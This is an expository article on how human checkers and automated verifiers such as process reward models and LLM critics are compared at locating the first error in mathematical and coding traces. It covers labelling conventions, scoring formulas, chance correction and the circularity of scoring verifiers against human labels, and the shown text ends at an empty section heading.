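# Human checkers and automated verifiers compared at locating errors in mathematical and coding traces

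## What is being located, by whom, and how it is scored

Error localization is the task of reading a step-by-step solution to find where it first goes wrong. Teachers do this when marking homework and programmers when reviewing code. It became a research topic of its own once language models began writing out their reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through bad steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to check model-written solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

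Both people and other models can look for these errors, but comparing them is difficult. Researchers reasonably disagree about which step counts as the first error, and the same verdicts can score well or poorly depending on the formula used.

### A trace with one slip

A trace is the written solution that someone is checking. It may be a mathematical argument, a program or a record of an agent's actions. Take this problem: pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5 dollars; Maya buys twice as many pens as notebooks and spends 44 dollars; how many items does she buy? A model might write:

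1. Let p be the number of pens and n the number of notebooks. Then 3p + 5n = 44.
2. Maya buys twice as many pens as notebooks, so n = 2p.
3. Substituting gives 3p + 10p = 44, so 13p = 44.
4. Then p = 44/13, which is about 3.4.
5. So n is about 6.8, and Maya buys about 10.2 items.

The error is in step 2, which reverses the relation. It should read p = 2n, which gives 8 pens, 4 notebooks and 12 items. The algebra in steps 3 to 5 is sound, but it uses the wrong relation, so the error carries through to the answer.

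A step is one unit of a trace, usually a numbered line or short paragraph in mathematics and a line in code. The first error is the earliest step that makes a false claim or an invalid move, here step 2. Detection requires a checker only to report correctly that the trace contains an error, while localization also requires the checker to name step 2.

Someone has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Some models break their text into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues instead told the models to number their steps as they wrote and to perform one logical operation in each. The choice affects how hard the task is.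 If steps 2 and 3 above were a single paragraph, a checker who had noticed only that "13p = 44" looked odd would get credit for finding the slip.

The ProcessBench task has since become a common format. The checker receives a problem and a solution with steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, and returns the index of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct. The right answer for Maya's trace is 1 because the count starts at zero. Anyone who gives people and models the same task should check the numbering, since people usually count from one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used a similar format a year before ProcessBench in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, for which they collected 2,186 traces on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects.

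### Rules to settle beforehand

The earliest error in a solution is not always the one that makes the final answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which step 2 of a physics solution puts a body at height 2R when the problem says R, while a separate mistake at step 7 determines the final number. They count step 2 as the first error because deciding which mistake mattered most requires a second, less reliable judgement. Most of the field also marks the earliest error, but published studies differ on several other points.

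Yeadon and colleagues do not count exploration, where a model tries an idea and drops it, as an error in itself. A model may apply conservation of energy correctly, find that it leads nowhere and move on. If it applies the principle incorrectly, that step is an error even if the model later abandons the approach. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a similar rule, under which a step remains incorrect if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 traces with a correct answer and an error in the reasoning, and in 8 of them the error was in an exploratory branch or the model itself repaired it. Exploration was also the largest source of disagreement among annotators in their pilot.

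*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite choice, though not quite explicitly. It tested process reward models (PRMs), which give each step of a trace a numerical score, on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. The first set had no errors. In the second, the model had made errors and then corrected them. The PRMs had to judge whether each solution was correct, and self-corrected solutions counted as correct. The best PRM's accuracy fell from 0.98 on the first set to 0.88 on the second, and the weakest PRM's fell from 0.79 to 0.27. Yang and colleagues treat this as a weakness of PRMs, and it probably is one for choosing among finished solutions. But a checker following the rule of Yeadon and colleagues would be right to flag every self-corrected trace.

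Studies differ more sharply on missing justification. Yeadon and colleagues accept a true statement in a proof even when no reason is given for it. In ProcessBench, an unjustified step is an error only if the gap undermines the solution. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest rule because its labels are produced with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Lean accepts no gaps, so a true but inadequately justified step can be labelled the first error.

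Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model, one on their Lean-based labels and one on an older set of human labels. The Lean-trained copy scored higher on four of five benchmarks but 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. They attribute the loss to ProcessBench's similarity to the other copy's training data and to its laxer rule on justification. Nobody has separated the two effects, so the 8.1-point gap is weak evidence of which copy is better at finding errors.

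Studies differ on how to label steps that reason properly from an earlier mistake, like steps 3 to 5 of Maya's trace. Zheng and colleagues consider their status debatable and label only the earliest error, and Tyen and colleagues had annotators stop there too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark every later step wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), on checking laboratory protocols, uses nearly the opposite convention, in which an upstream error does not automatically make the unchanged steps after it wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), on reasoning about sound recordings, labels a later step correct if it merely restates the current position and incorrect if it uses the mistake to reach a new conclusion. Yang and colleagues add that a step becomes correct again if it repairs the mistake or starts again from a sound basis.

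Under all these conventions, the first error in Maya's trace is step 2. They differ only when a score counts every step, and a mismatch can then make a comparison invalid. PRMBench, another benchmark for PRMs, marks only the erroneous steps as wrong by default. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had told their models to mark everything after the first error as wrong too, so the default score would have penalized every model for following the instructions. They therefore scored only the first error. *MPBench* (2025) has separate tests for finding the first error and finding all of them.

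### Where an error starts and where it shows

Many readers would miss the error in step 2 of Maya's trace. "Twice as many pens as notebooks, so n = 2p" sounds right because the words and the symbols come in the same order. The error becomes obvious at step 4, where Maya buys 3.4 pens. A checker who names step 4 has noticed a real problem but gets no credit for localization, because the error is in step 2.

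Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, base a method on this gap between where an error originates and where it becomes visible. The usual automated procedure moves forward through the trace, checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, and reports the first step that fails. Wang and colleagues also check whether each step can support the next one. Where the two checks conflict, their method breaks that stretch of the trace into smaller pieces and checks them again. It then selects at most five candidate steps, rewrites each one, tests whether the inconsistency disappears, and picks the most likely origin.

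The clearest evidence comes from an arithmetic task with adjustable depth. At depth 2, a forward-only method scored 99.4% and the paper's method 98.4%. At depth 8, they scored 46.6% and 56.5%. The advantage appears when errors can propagate further, as the paper's account predicts. Results on ordinary school mathematics were mixed. With Qwen2.5-72B, one of the underlying models, the share of faulty traces in which the right step was named rose from 71.0% to 76.8%, but the share of clean traces passed fell from 97.4% to 90.7%, so some of the gain came with more false alarms.

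A worked case from Wang and colleagues shows that the correct answer can depend on which of the rules above is used. A trace about a boy with type 1 diabetes commits to an unsupported causal claim at step 2, continues plausibly, and at step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" (beta cells produce insulin; furosemide is a diuretic). The forward-only method located the error at step 5, which Wang and colleagues count as a miss. But if the claim at step 2 is merely unsupported and not false, it would not count as an error under the rule of Yeadon and colleagues, and step 5 would be the right answer.

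Late flags are common in practice. Yeadon and colleagues sort faulty traces by whether the flag falls before the first error, on it, after it or nowhere. Eight language models that read the traces without knowing the correct answers flagged too early in 14.7% of faulty traces, too late in 20.9% and not at all in 38.3%. When the models also saw the correct answer, misses fell to 16.5% and late flags rose to 34.7%. This would fit models working backwards from a wrong conclusion, though the study cannot confirm it. If a model then redoes the work from a step flagged too late, the part it keeps still contains the original mistake, as *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) points out.

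### The checkers

A human checker is a person who reads a trace to find errors. Checkers vary widely in expertise. Tyen and colleagues used annotators without domain expertise, which is enough for sorting words, while Yeadon and colleagues needed physicists. In most of this literature, people supply the reference labels, which are the verdicts a study treats as correct. Studies much less often score how well people find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) is one of the exceptions. Its participants searched for errors in 42 traces, each with one inserted error, a mistake planted on purpose. The errors in ProcessBench and in the physics study are natural errors, which the models made themselves.

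Process reward models (PRMs) came out of a debate about how to train models to reason. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding a model for its final answer with rewarding it for each step, and the two worked about equally well on grade-school mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at a larger scale on harder problems, and step-level feedback was clearly better. They hired labelers to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 of the labels as PRM800K, the older set of human labels mentioned above. They supervised each solution only up to its first incorrect step, partly to limit labelling costs, and that decision did much to make finding the first error the standard task. A PRM trained on such labels scores every step, and a simple rule turns the scores into a verdict, for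 instance by naming the first step that scores below 0.5, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

A critic is a language model that reads a trace and writes out what is wrong and where, which gives a person something to check. William Saunders and colleagues in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024, trained models to write critiques that would help human evaluators. Zheng and colleagues then showed that critics don't need special training. They prompted general-purpose models to go through a solution paragraph by paragraph and return the index of the earliest error, and the best of these models outperformed the PRMs of the time. The distinction between critics and PRMs has since become less clear. For example, the verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained has "PRM" in its name, but it writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps.

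### Turning verdicts into scores

Suppose there are 100 traces, 40 faulty and 60 clean. Checker A flags 30 faulty traces and 12 clean ones, and names the right step in 18 of the faulty ones. Checker B flags 24 faulty traces and 6 clean ones, and names the right step in 22 of the faulty ones.

| Score | Formula | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | faulty traces flagged ÷ all faulty traces | 30/40 = 0.75 | 24/40 = 0.60 |
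| Specificity | clean traces passed ÷ all clean traces | 48/60 = 0.80 | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) ÷ 2 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| Exact localization (L) | right step named ÷ all faulty traces | 18/40 = 0.45 | 22/40 = 0.55 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 2 × L × specificity ÷ (L + specificity) | 0.576 | 0.683 |

The same verdicts give Checker A a respectable 0.775 on one measure and a mediocre 0.45 on another. The ranking also depends on the measure, with A ahead on recall and balanced accuracy and B ahead on the rest. A may be the better choice for someone deciding which solutions to send back, but someone who has to repair them would prefer B.

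ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of exact localization and specificity. In most of machine learning, F1 is instead the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are justified. Checker A has a precision of 30/42, or 0.71, so its standard F1 is 0.73, while its ProcessBench F1 is 0.576. Zheng and colleagues chose a harmonic mean because it penalizes checkers that do well on one measure and badly on the other. A checker that flags everything, or passes everything, scores zero on ProcessBench F1 and 0.5 on balanced accuracy.

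DeepSeek-V4 Flash, one of the eight models in the physics study, flagged 94.5% of all traces. It had the highest recall of the eight, 0.972, but its specificity was 0.078 and its balanced accuracy was 0.525, barely above chance. Balanced accuracy can also be misleading. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a checker that knew the correct answers, ignored the reasoning, and flagged a trace whenever its final answer was wrong would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888 without locating a single error. This is a strong reason to report localization next to any detection score.

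Some studies give one overall accuracy, the share of all traces with exactly the right verdict. For checker A that is (18 + 48)/100, or 0.66. This figure depends on the mix of traces. If 85 of the 100 had been faulty and A had kept the same rates, it would be 0.50. The same problem affects the results of Tyen and colleagues, whose collection was made up mostly of faulty traces. When they asked GPT-4 about each step separately instead of the whole trace, its overall accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.9%. But across the models they compared, accuracy on clean traces fell considerably as the prompting moved from one question per trace to a chain of reasoning about each step. On a collection with more clean traces, the change might have lowered overall accuracy.

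Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran four recent commercial models on both ProcessBench and PRMBench. The models scored between 80 and 85 on ProcessBench's F1 and between 47 and 49 on PRMBench's first-error accuracy. Both the traces and the formulas differ, so the gap does not show that the models are better at locating errors on ProcessBench than on PRMBench.

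### Allowing for lucky guesses

A checker that flags a ten-step trace and picks a step at random has one chance in ten of being right. Exact localization therefore contains some luck, and it contains more when traces are short or when the checker flags a lot. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this by working out the score that a checker would get if it flagged exactly the same traces but chose each step at random. Call that chance rate C. The corrected score is

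skill = (L − C) ÷ (1 − C)

which is 0 for random placement and 1 for perfect localization. If all 40 faulty traces in the example have ten steps, checker A's 30 flags would produce 3 lucky hits, so C is 3/40, or 0.075, and skill is 0.375/0.925, or about 0.41. With five-step traces there would be 6 lucky hits, C would be 0.15, and skill would drop to about 0.35. In the physics study, the correction took the models' average localization without the correct answers from 0.261 to 0.199.

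Yeadon and colleagues also tried accepting any verdict within one step of the reference label, which seems fair because experts themselves often name different steps. This raised the average score by 0.111, but it raised the chance rate by 0.136. After correction for chance, the strict and lenient scores were almost the same, at 0.199 and 0.201, so the results don't support the idea that the models were nearly right.

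Random placement, however, is an easy baseline to beat. In ProcessBench a large share of errors fall in the first few steps, so a checker that always guessed "step 2" could beat a random one without reading anything. The models in the physics study also flagged early steps more often than late ones, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline with the same bias would be stricter. As another safeguard, the human participants who searched the 42 traces had to name the step and then choose the type of error from five options, three of which were decoys. Someone with only a vague suspicion about a step would have trouble choosing the right type.

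## Making the reference labels, and the circularity of scoring verifiers against people

Comparing people with verifiers is awkward because people usually supply the reference labels against which both are scored.

### The circle

Suppose the expert who labelled Maya's trace missed the slip in step 2 and noticed only the 3.4 pens in step 4, so the reference label is step 4. A verifier that correctly names step 2 gets no credit, while one that makes the same mistake as the expert gets full marks.

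If human labels define the truth, the labelers score 100% by definition, and no verifier can score higher. If the labelers are wrong on 5% of traces, a perfect verifier scores 95%, while one that reproduces their mistakes can score 100%. A few bad labels can't explain why a weak verifier agrees with people on only 60% of traces, but they matter a great deal once verifiers agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, as the strongest models now do.

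Using the joint verdict of a panel of experts as the reference makes the scoring slightly less circular. A study can then score an expert outside the panel against that reference, and a verifier can outscore that expert, though it still can't outscore the panel.

### How the labels get made

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had their doctoral-level annotators take an exam and a tutorial. The annotators still hesitated over Olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions but told them to inspect every step anyway. Three experts read each trace. If they disagreed, more experts joined, up to five, until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the trace if no three agreed, which happened for about 30% of traces.

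Among the traces that survived, the first three experts agreed straight away on these shares:

| Source of the problems | Faulty traces | Clean traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agree much more readily that a trace has no errors than on where a faulty one goes wrong. This is partly because there is only one way to pass a trace but many steps to blame for an error. Agreement also falls steadily as the problems get harder, so the discarded traces were presumably mostly faulty ones on hard problems. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier and removes the traces on which a verifier might have settled a disagreement between experts. A verifier's score on the remaining traces therefore doesn't measure how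 well it would do on the full range of traces that models write.

The three-of-five rule also introduces a bias toward errors that are easy to notice. If two experts spot a subtle slip at step 2 and three notice only the absurd result at step 6, the label is step 6.

Zheng and colleagues also discarded traces that had a wrong final answer even though the experts had agreed that every step was correct. Unless the reference answer was itself wrong, three people with doctoral-level training had overlooked the same error. Such traces made up fewer than 1% of the total, mostly on Olympiad problems. These shared misses could be detected only because the final answer was wrong. When a trace reaches the right answer through a faulty step, there is no such signal, and an expert who has the matching reference answer has less reason to be suspicious. The rate of shared misses could well be higher in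 those traces.

The way disputes are handled can change an agreement figure considerably. In a test of *AlphaDiana*, a system for measuring AI agents (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), three annotators sorted 60 segments of agent traces by function, such as planning or verification, without seeing a model's labels. The model agreed with individual annotators 76.0% of the time on average, and with their majority vote 90.9% of the time. Part of the increase comes from voting, which cancels individual slips, and part from dropping the five segments that had no majority. The annotators agreed with each other on only 63.2% of segments, so the 90.9% figure alone would make the labels look much more settled than they were.

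Dropping disputed traces sometimes makes little difference. In a separate exercise, Zhou and colleagues had two people and a model mark which of 17 kinds of error occurred in each agent trace, and left out nine traces whose outcome nobody could resolve. Including those nine changed the agreement figures by less than a point.

PRM800K, the set of step labels from Lightman and colleagues, has a different limitation. Because many of its test solutions stop at the first error, Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 that could serve as test cases for finding errors. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) still used its labels to build *PRMBench*, a benchmark of planted errors. They took PRM800K solutions whose steps were all labeled "correct", filtered out low-quality ones, and had GPT-4o put errors into the rest. Any error that both the original labelers and the filter missed remains in a step that PRMBench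 counts as correct.

A PRM trained on PRM800K would thus be tested on some of the same human judgements it was trained on. Song and colleagues tested one such model, Llemma-PRM800k-7B. It scored 52.0, compared with 50.0 for random guessing, so the overlap helped it little.

### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, published enough detail about their labelling to estimate how much the circularity distorts a verifier's score. They collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs over four weeks. Every judge had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it.

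The judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect, so this is detection, not localization, although they could also highlight and comment on individual sentences. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in Olympiad marking, so it could pass with a small, easily fixed computational mistake that a checker looking for the first error should flag. But a proof failed if it called a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious. Judges could abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

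Before the main grading, four experienced judges tried the procedure on about 300 proofs. They graded roughly 35% of these twice, and Dekoninck and colleagues used their feedback to clarify the instructions. Over the whole project, about 10% of proofs received two grades, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of them. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

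Dekoninck and colleagues then asked language models to grade 292 of the proofs. The table shows each model's agreement with the human labels for a single attempt and for a majority vote over five.

| Judge | Single attempt | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Human (agreement between two judges) | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok-4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
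| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof without reading it would score 64%. GPT-4.1 scored lower. The 95% intervals for the leading models extend three to four points either way, which is too wide to rank them.

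Dekoninck and colleagues trained OPC-R1-8B, a small model, on 1,733 proofs graded by the same panel. On a single attempt it beat R1-Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, by 13.1 points. The lead shrank to 2.9 points on 560 proofs for undergraduate problems, which its training data almost entirely left out. Harder mathematics may explain some of that. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was not trained on the panel's grades, also dropped on the undergraduate proofs, from 85.4% to 70.9%. But the smaller lead is also consistent with part of the gain having come from learning how this panel marks this kind of proof, and Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that the shared distribution may inflate the score.

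Most models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the right verdict on 79.4% of its own, against 80.6% to 91.6% for those of three other models. For o3 the figures were 76.9% against 84.8% to 87.8%, and for o4-mini 81.3% against 83.1% to 86.9%. Only Qwen3-235B-A22B did best on its own. The intervals are three to five points either way, so only the larger gaps are informative, but the pattern suggests that a model can miss a mistake on rereading for the same reason it made it. This is a reason not to have the same model write the traces and help label them. The corpus has this problem to some extent, because the judges could see o4-mini's summaries of possible issues for much of the project.

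### From agreement to accuracy

The 90.4% in the "human" row is not an accuracy. It is how often two people gave the same verdict. To turn it into an accuracy, assume that every judge has the same chance p of being wrong on any proof, and that two judges' mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This rearranges to p² − p + 0.048 = 0, so p = (1 − √0.808) ÷ 2, or about 0.05. (The other root, 0.95, would mean the judges were nearly always wrong.) On these assumptions, a single judge is right about 95% of the time.

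GPT-5's majority vote deserves the same treatment. Let a be its agreement with the labels, 0.908, and t its true accuracy. It agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p

t = (a − p) ÷ (1 − 2p) = (0.908 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.953

GPT-5 then scores about the same as a single human judge. More generally, if all errors are independent, a verifier that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other must be more accurate than they are. This avoids the circularity of scoring verifiers against people, but only if we accept the assumption of independence.

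Without it, we can infer much less from the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proofs have the wrong label, and GPT-5 disagrees with the label on 92 of the 1,000.

- In the best case, all 50 wrong labels are among those 92. GPT-5 was right about them and wrong about the other 42, so its accuracy is 95.8%, which is a + p.
- In the worst case, all 50 are among the 908 proofs where GPT-5 agreed with the label. It repeated every one of the judges' mistakes and was wrong on all 92 disagreements as well. That makes 142 errors and an accuracy of 85.8%, which is a − p.

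The independent estimate of 95.3% is almost at the top of this range. It assumes that GPT-5 catches about 48 of the judges' 50 mistakes. I find that hard to believe if the mistakes are mostly subtle errors that a careful reader overlooked, because errors that are hard for people to spot are often hard for models too.

The estimate of p has the same weakness. Whenever two judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 9.6% of proofs with split verdicts account for an error rate of 4.8% per judge. Mistakes that both judges make come on top of that and don't show up as disagreement at all. If both are wrong on a share s of the proofs, then

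p = 0.048 + s

Independence puts s at about 0.003. If subtle errors fooled both judges on 5% of proofs instead, p would be 9.8%. GPT-5's accuracy could then lie anywhere from 81.0% to 99.4%. (The upper limit is no longer a + p, because there are now more wrong labels than disagreements.)

The formula also treats wrong passes and wrong fails alike. If most of the judges' mistakes are overlooked errors, as the coordinator's reviews suggest, then the wrong labels are mainly among the proofs marked correct. Only 36% of the test proofs are marked correct, so a 5% error rate overall could mean that about one in seven of them is faulty. A strict verifier that rejected those faulty proofs would be scored as raising false alarms.

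The 90.8% and 90.4% figures are also hard to compare because they come from different sets of proofs. The human figure covers all the double-graded proofs in the corpus, about 500, and the GPT-5 figure covers the 292 test proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because they drew the test proofs uniformly. But perhaps a fifth of the double grading took place in the pilot, with experienced judges and unfinished instructions, and it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower the human figure. GPT-5 also had five attempts at each proof, while a person had one. These differences wouldn't overturn a large gap, but the gap is only 0.4 points. "Human-level" fairly describes GPT-5's agreement with the labels. Whether it also describes GPT-5's accuracy depends on how many errors the judges and GPT-5 both missed, which these figures don't measure.

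### Reopening the disputes

One remedy is to have someone new judge the proofs on which people and verifiers disagree. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, did this with 1,000 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of Olympiad proofs with expert grades. Three inexpensive models graded every proof, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. This rule disagreed with the human grade on 121 proofs. Of these, the rule passed 45 and the human grader passed the other 76.

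Grayzel picked 40 of the disputed proofs and had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regrade them without the human grade or the other models' scores. The new grades supported the human on 22 proofs and the models on 18. They supported the human on 15 of the 25 proofs where the models had been more lenient than the human, and on 7 of the 15 where the models had been stricter.

If the same rate held across all 121 disputes, about 58 human labels would change, and the models' agreement with the reference would rise from 87.9% to about 94%. I would treat these estimates with caution, because forty proofs is a small sample and the new grader was another language model, which may share blind spots with the first three. The scoring scale also created some of the disputes. The models could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 as the pass mark, so a model that thought a proof deserved 5 had to choose between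 1 and 6. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed against the human's verdict, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5.

GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument in its explanations and based its verdict on one technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. That is a question about the marking rules, and mathematical skill can't settle it until someone sets the rule.

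The design also favors the verifiers. Reopening only the disputed labels can raise a verifier's score but never lower it, because each label either stays the same or changes to match the verifier's. Nobody rechecked the 879 proofs on which the human and the models agreed, so any errors they all missed remained undetected. A fairer design would also recheck a random sample of these proofs.

Outside mathematics, *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models without treating either as the reference. Three trained human coders and five language models tagged 2,560 messages from schoolteachers, using a list of 72 codes. To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues divided the number of codes two coders shared by the number either had used. Agreement was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. A conventional study would report the lower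 figure as poor performance by the models.

An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets in random order, without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 human-against-model comparisons with a clear preference, the researcher chose the human's codes 265 times and the model's 250 times, a split consistent with chance. Results varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 58.8% of its comparisons with people and Claude Haiku 4.5 winning 37.3%.

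For some codes, the human coders agreed with each other but the researcher still preferred the models' reading. For the code marking the teaching of English language skills, the researcher endorsed 61% of the disputed labels applied by a model and 30% of those applied by a person. Liu and colleagues think the human coders shared a habit of applying such codes too sparingly. The researcher favored the human coders on other codes, such as "tiered scaffolding" (adapting a task to pupils at different levels), endorsing 86% of the disputed labels applied by a person and 27% of those applied by a model.

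All of this rests on one researcher's preferences, and Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. The figures for single codes are also based on few disputed pairs, with a median of 18. The analogy with mathematics is limited too, because two readings of a teacher's message can both be reasonable, whereas step 2 of Maya's trace is false whoever reads it. But in either field, a shared human habit can produce high agreement, and measuring agreement alone cannot reveal that habit.

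### Planting errors or waiting for them

If somebody plants an error in a trace, its location is known without anyone having to find it. A study can then score human readers as well as verifiers, and a verifier can score higher than every human reader. Nat McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs for this purpose in their study of critics of computer code. In PRMBench, GPT-4o planted the errors, using a separate prompt for each kind.

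Planting errors reliably is hard. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of PRMBench and judged just over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, several hundred of its 6,216 items have a doubtful label.

One of the examples Song and colleagues print has a problem of this kind. The original solution computes a product of cosines, and by step 6 has correctly reduced the task to finding sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then added a detour through the formula for the *sum* of two sines. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, on the grounds that the problem needs a product. But the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false statement is in step 12, which replaces 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8), about 1.31, with √2.

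Step 12 is the first error under the usual definition, but a checker who named it would be wrong according to the label. One of the Gemini models rated steps 9 and 11 as fully valid, and both verdicts counted against it. The trace ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x".

Even well-made inserted errors differ from natural ones. Natural errors in ProcessBench tend to come early, while in PRMBench the first planted error comes on average at step 7.8 of a 13.4-step trace. PRMBench also plants redundant steps and circular reasoning, which wouldn't count as errors in many other benchmarks. A natural error usually comes from a misunderstanding that shapes the rest of the trace, while a planted one may stand out from the steps around it. Zheng and colleagues chose natural errors for ProcessBench because they wanted results that would apply to real use.

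I would use both natural and inserted errors. Natural errors are the better guide to how a checker will do on the traces a model produces. Inserted errors are better for comparing people with verifiers, because their locations are known without relying on the judgment of either. They can also test the labelers. If a study slips 100 traces with planted errors into the labeling queue and the labelers pass 12 of them, it can estimate their miss rate directly, without assuming that two labelers err independently. The estimate holds only for errors about as visible as the planted ones, and the subtle natural errors that cause problems may be harder to see.

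### Other ways out of the circle

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, searched for mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later posted a revision with a comment about a flawed lemma, proposition or theorem. They found 100 papers with 109 errors. This reference is appealing because the errors occurred naturally and competent authors initially missed all of them.

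Authors disclose only the errors they know about, so if a verifier finds a real error that they didn't disclose, it is counted as a false alarm. The measured precision is therefore a lower bound, as Barkallah and colleagues point out. Recall is more reliable, and both of the methods they compared still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. The authors' comments can also be vague. One entry rests on a note about "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma, which could mean a false claim or a misprint. A label like this also gives only the error's location, so a verifier that objects to the right lemma for the wrong reason gets full credit.

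To check the reasons as well, Barkallah and colleagues used referee reports from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians assess AI-written proofs of research problems. From 39 solutions, they dropped those by one system whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only the solutions on which all the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, 13 of which were flawed, with 24 errors in total.

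They describe precision on this set as directly measurable. I think that is too strong, because it assumes that two or three referees found every error. The set also has only three correct proofs, so it provides very little evidence about how often a verifier would flag a correct one. The evaluation is also circular in a new way, because GPT-5.5 condensed the referees' reports into the list of errors, checked the proofs, and decided whether its findings matched the list.

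For computer programs, tests provide reference labels without anyone having to judge each case. If a program returns the wrong output for a valid input, it contains a bug, whatever its reviewers thought. But a failed test doesn't show where the bug is. For example, a short program meant to return the largest number in a list might start by setting "best" to 0, then replace it whenever it finds a larger number. Given −3 and −1, it returns 0 instead of −1. The wrong value appears when the last line returns "best", but the bug is in the first line, where "best" is set to 0.

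A study can treat the lines changed in a later repair as the error's location, but two programmers may repair the same bug in different places. Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a program is correct than failing one is that it's wrong. This program, for example, passes every test that includes a positive number, despite its bug. A correct program can still fail, though, if whoever wrote the tests misread the specification.

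In mathematics the nearest equivalent is machine-checked proof, since a program such as Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. But most traces are in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to translate them before Lean can check them. The translator may fix an error in the original without saying so, or introduce a new one. If the translation fails to compile, the cause may be an error in the trace, an error in the translation, or a gap that a human reader would accept. Barkallah and colleagues add that the formal libraries don't yet cover much of modern research mathematics.

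The remaining method is human adjudication with the sources hidden. An adjudicator receives the trace and two proposed verdicts in random order, one from a person and one from a verifier, and decides whether one, both or neither is right. Only this method works directly on natural errors of any kind, including those in traces that no program can test. Putting both verdicts in the same short format, such as a step number and one sentence of explanation, helps hide their sources, because a model's prose can be easy to recognize.

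The adjudicator is still a person, however, often with the same training as the original labelers and prone to the same oversights. Comparing two candidate errors is easier than searching the trace from scratch, but if both verdicts pass a faulty trace, the adjudicator has no particular reason to look harder. Planting a few errors among those agreed cases would at least show how often that happens.

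## Measuring how well people locate errors

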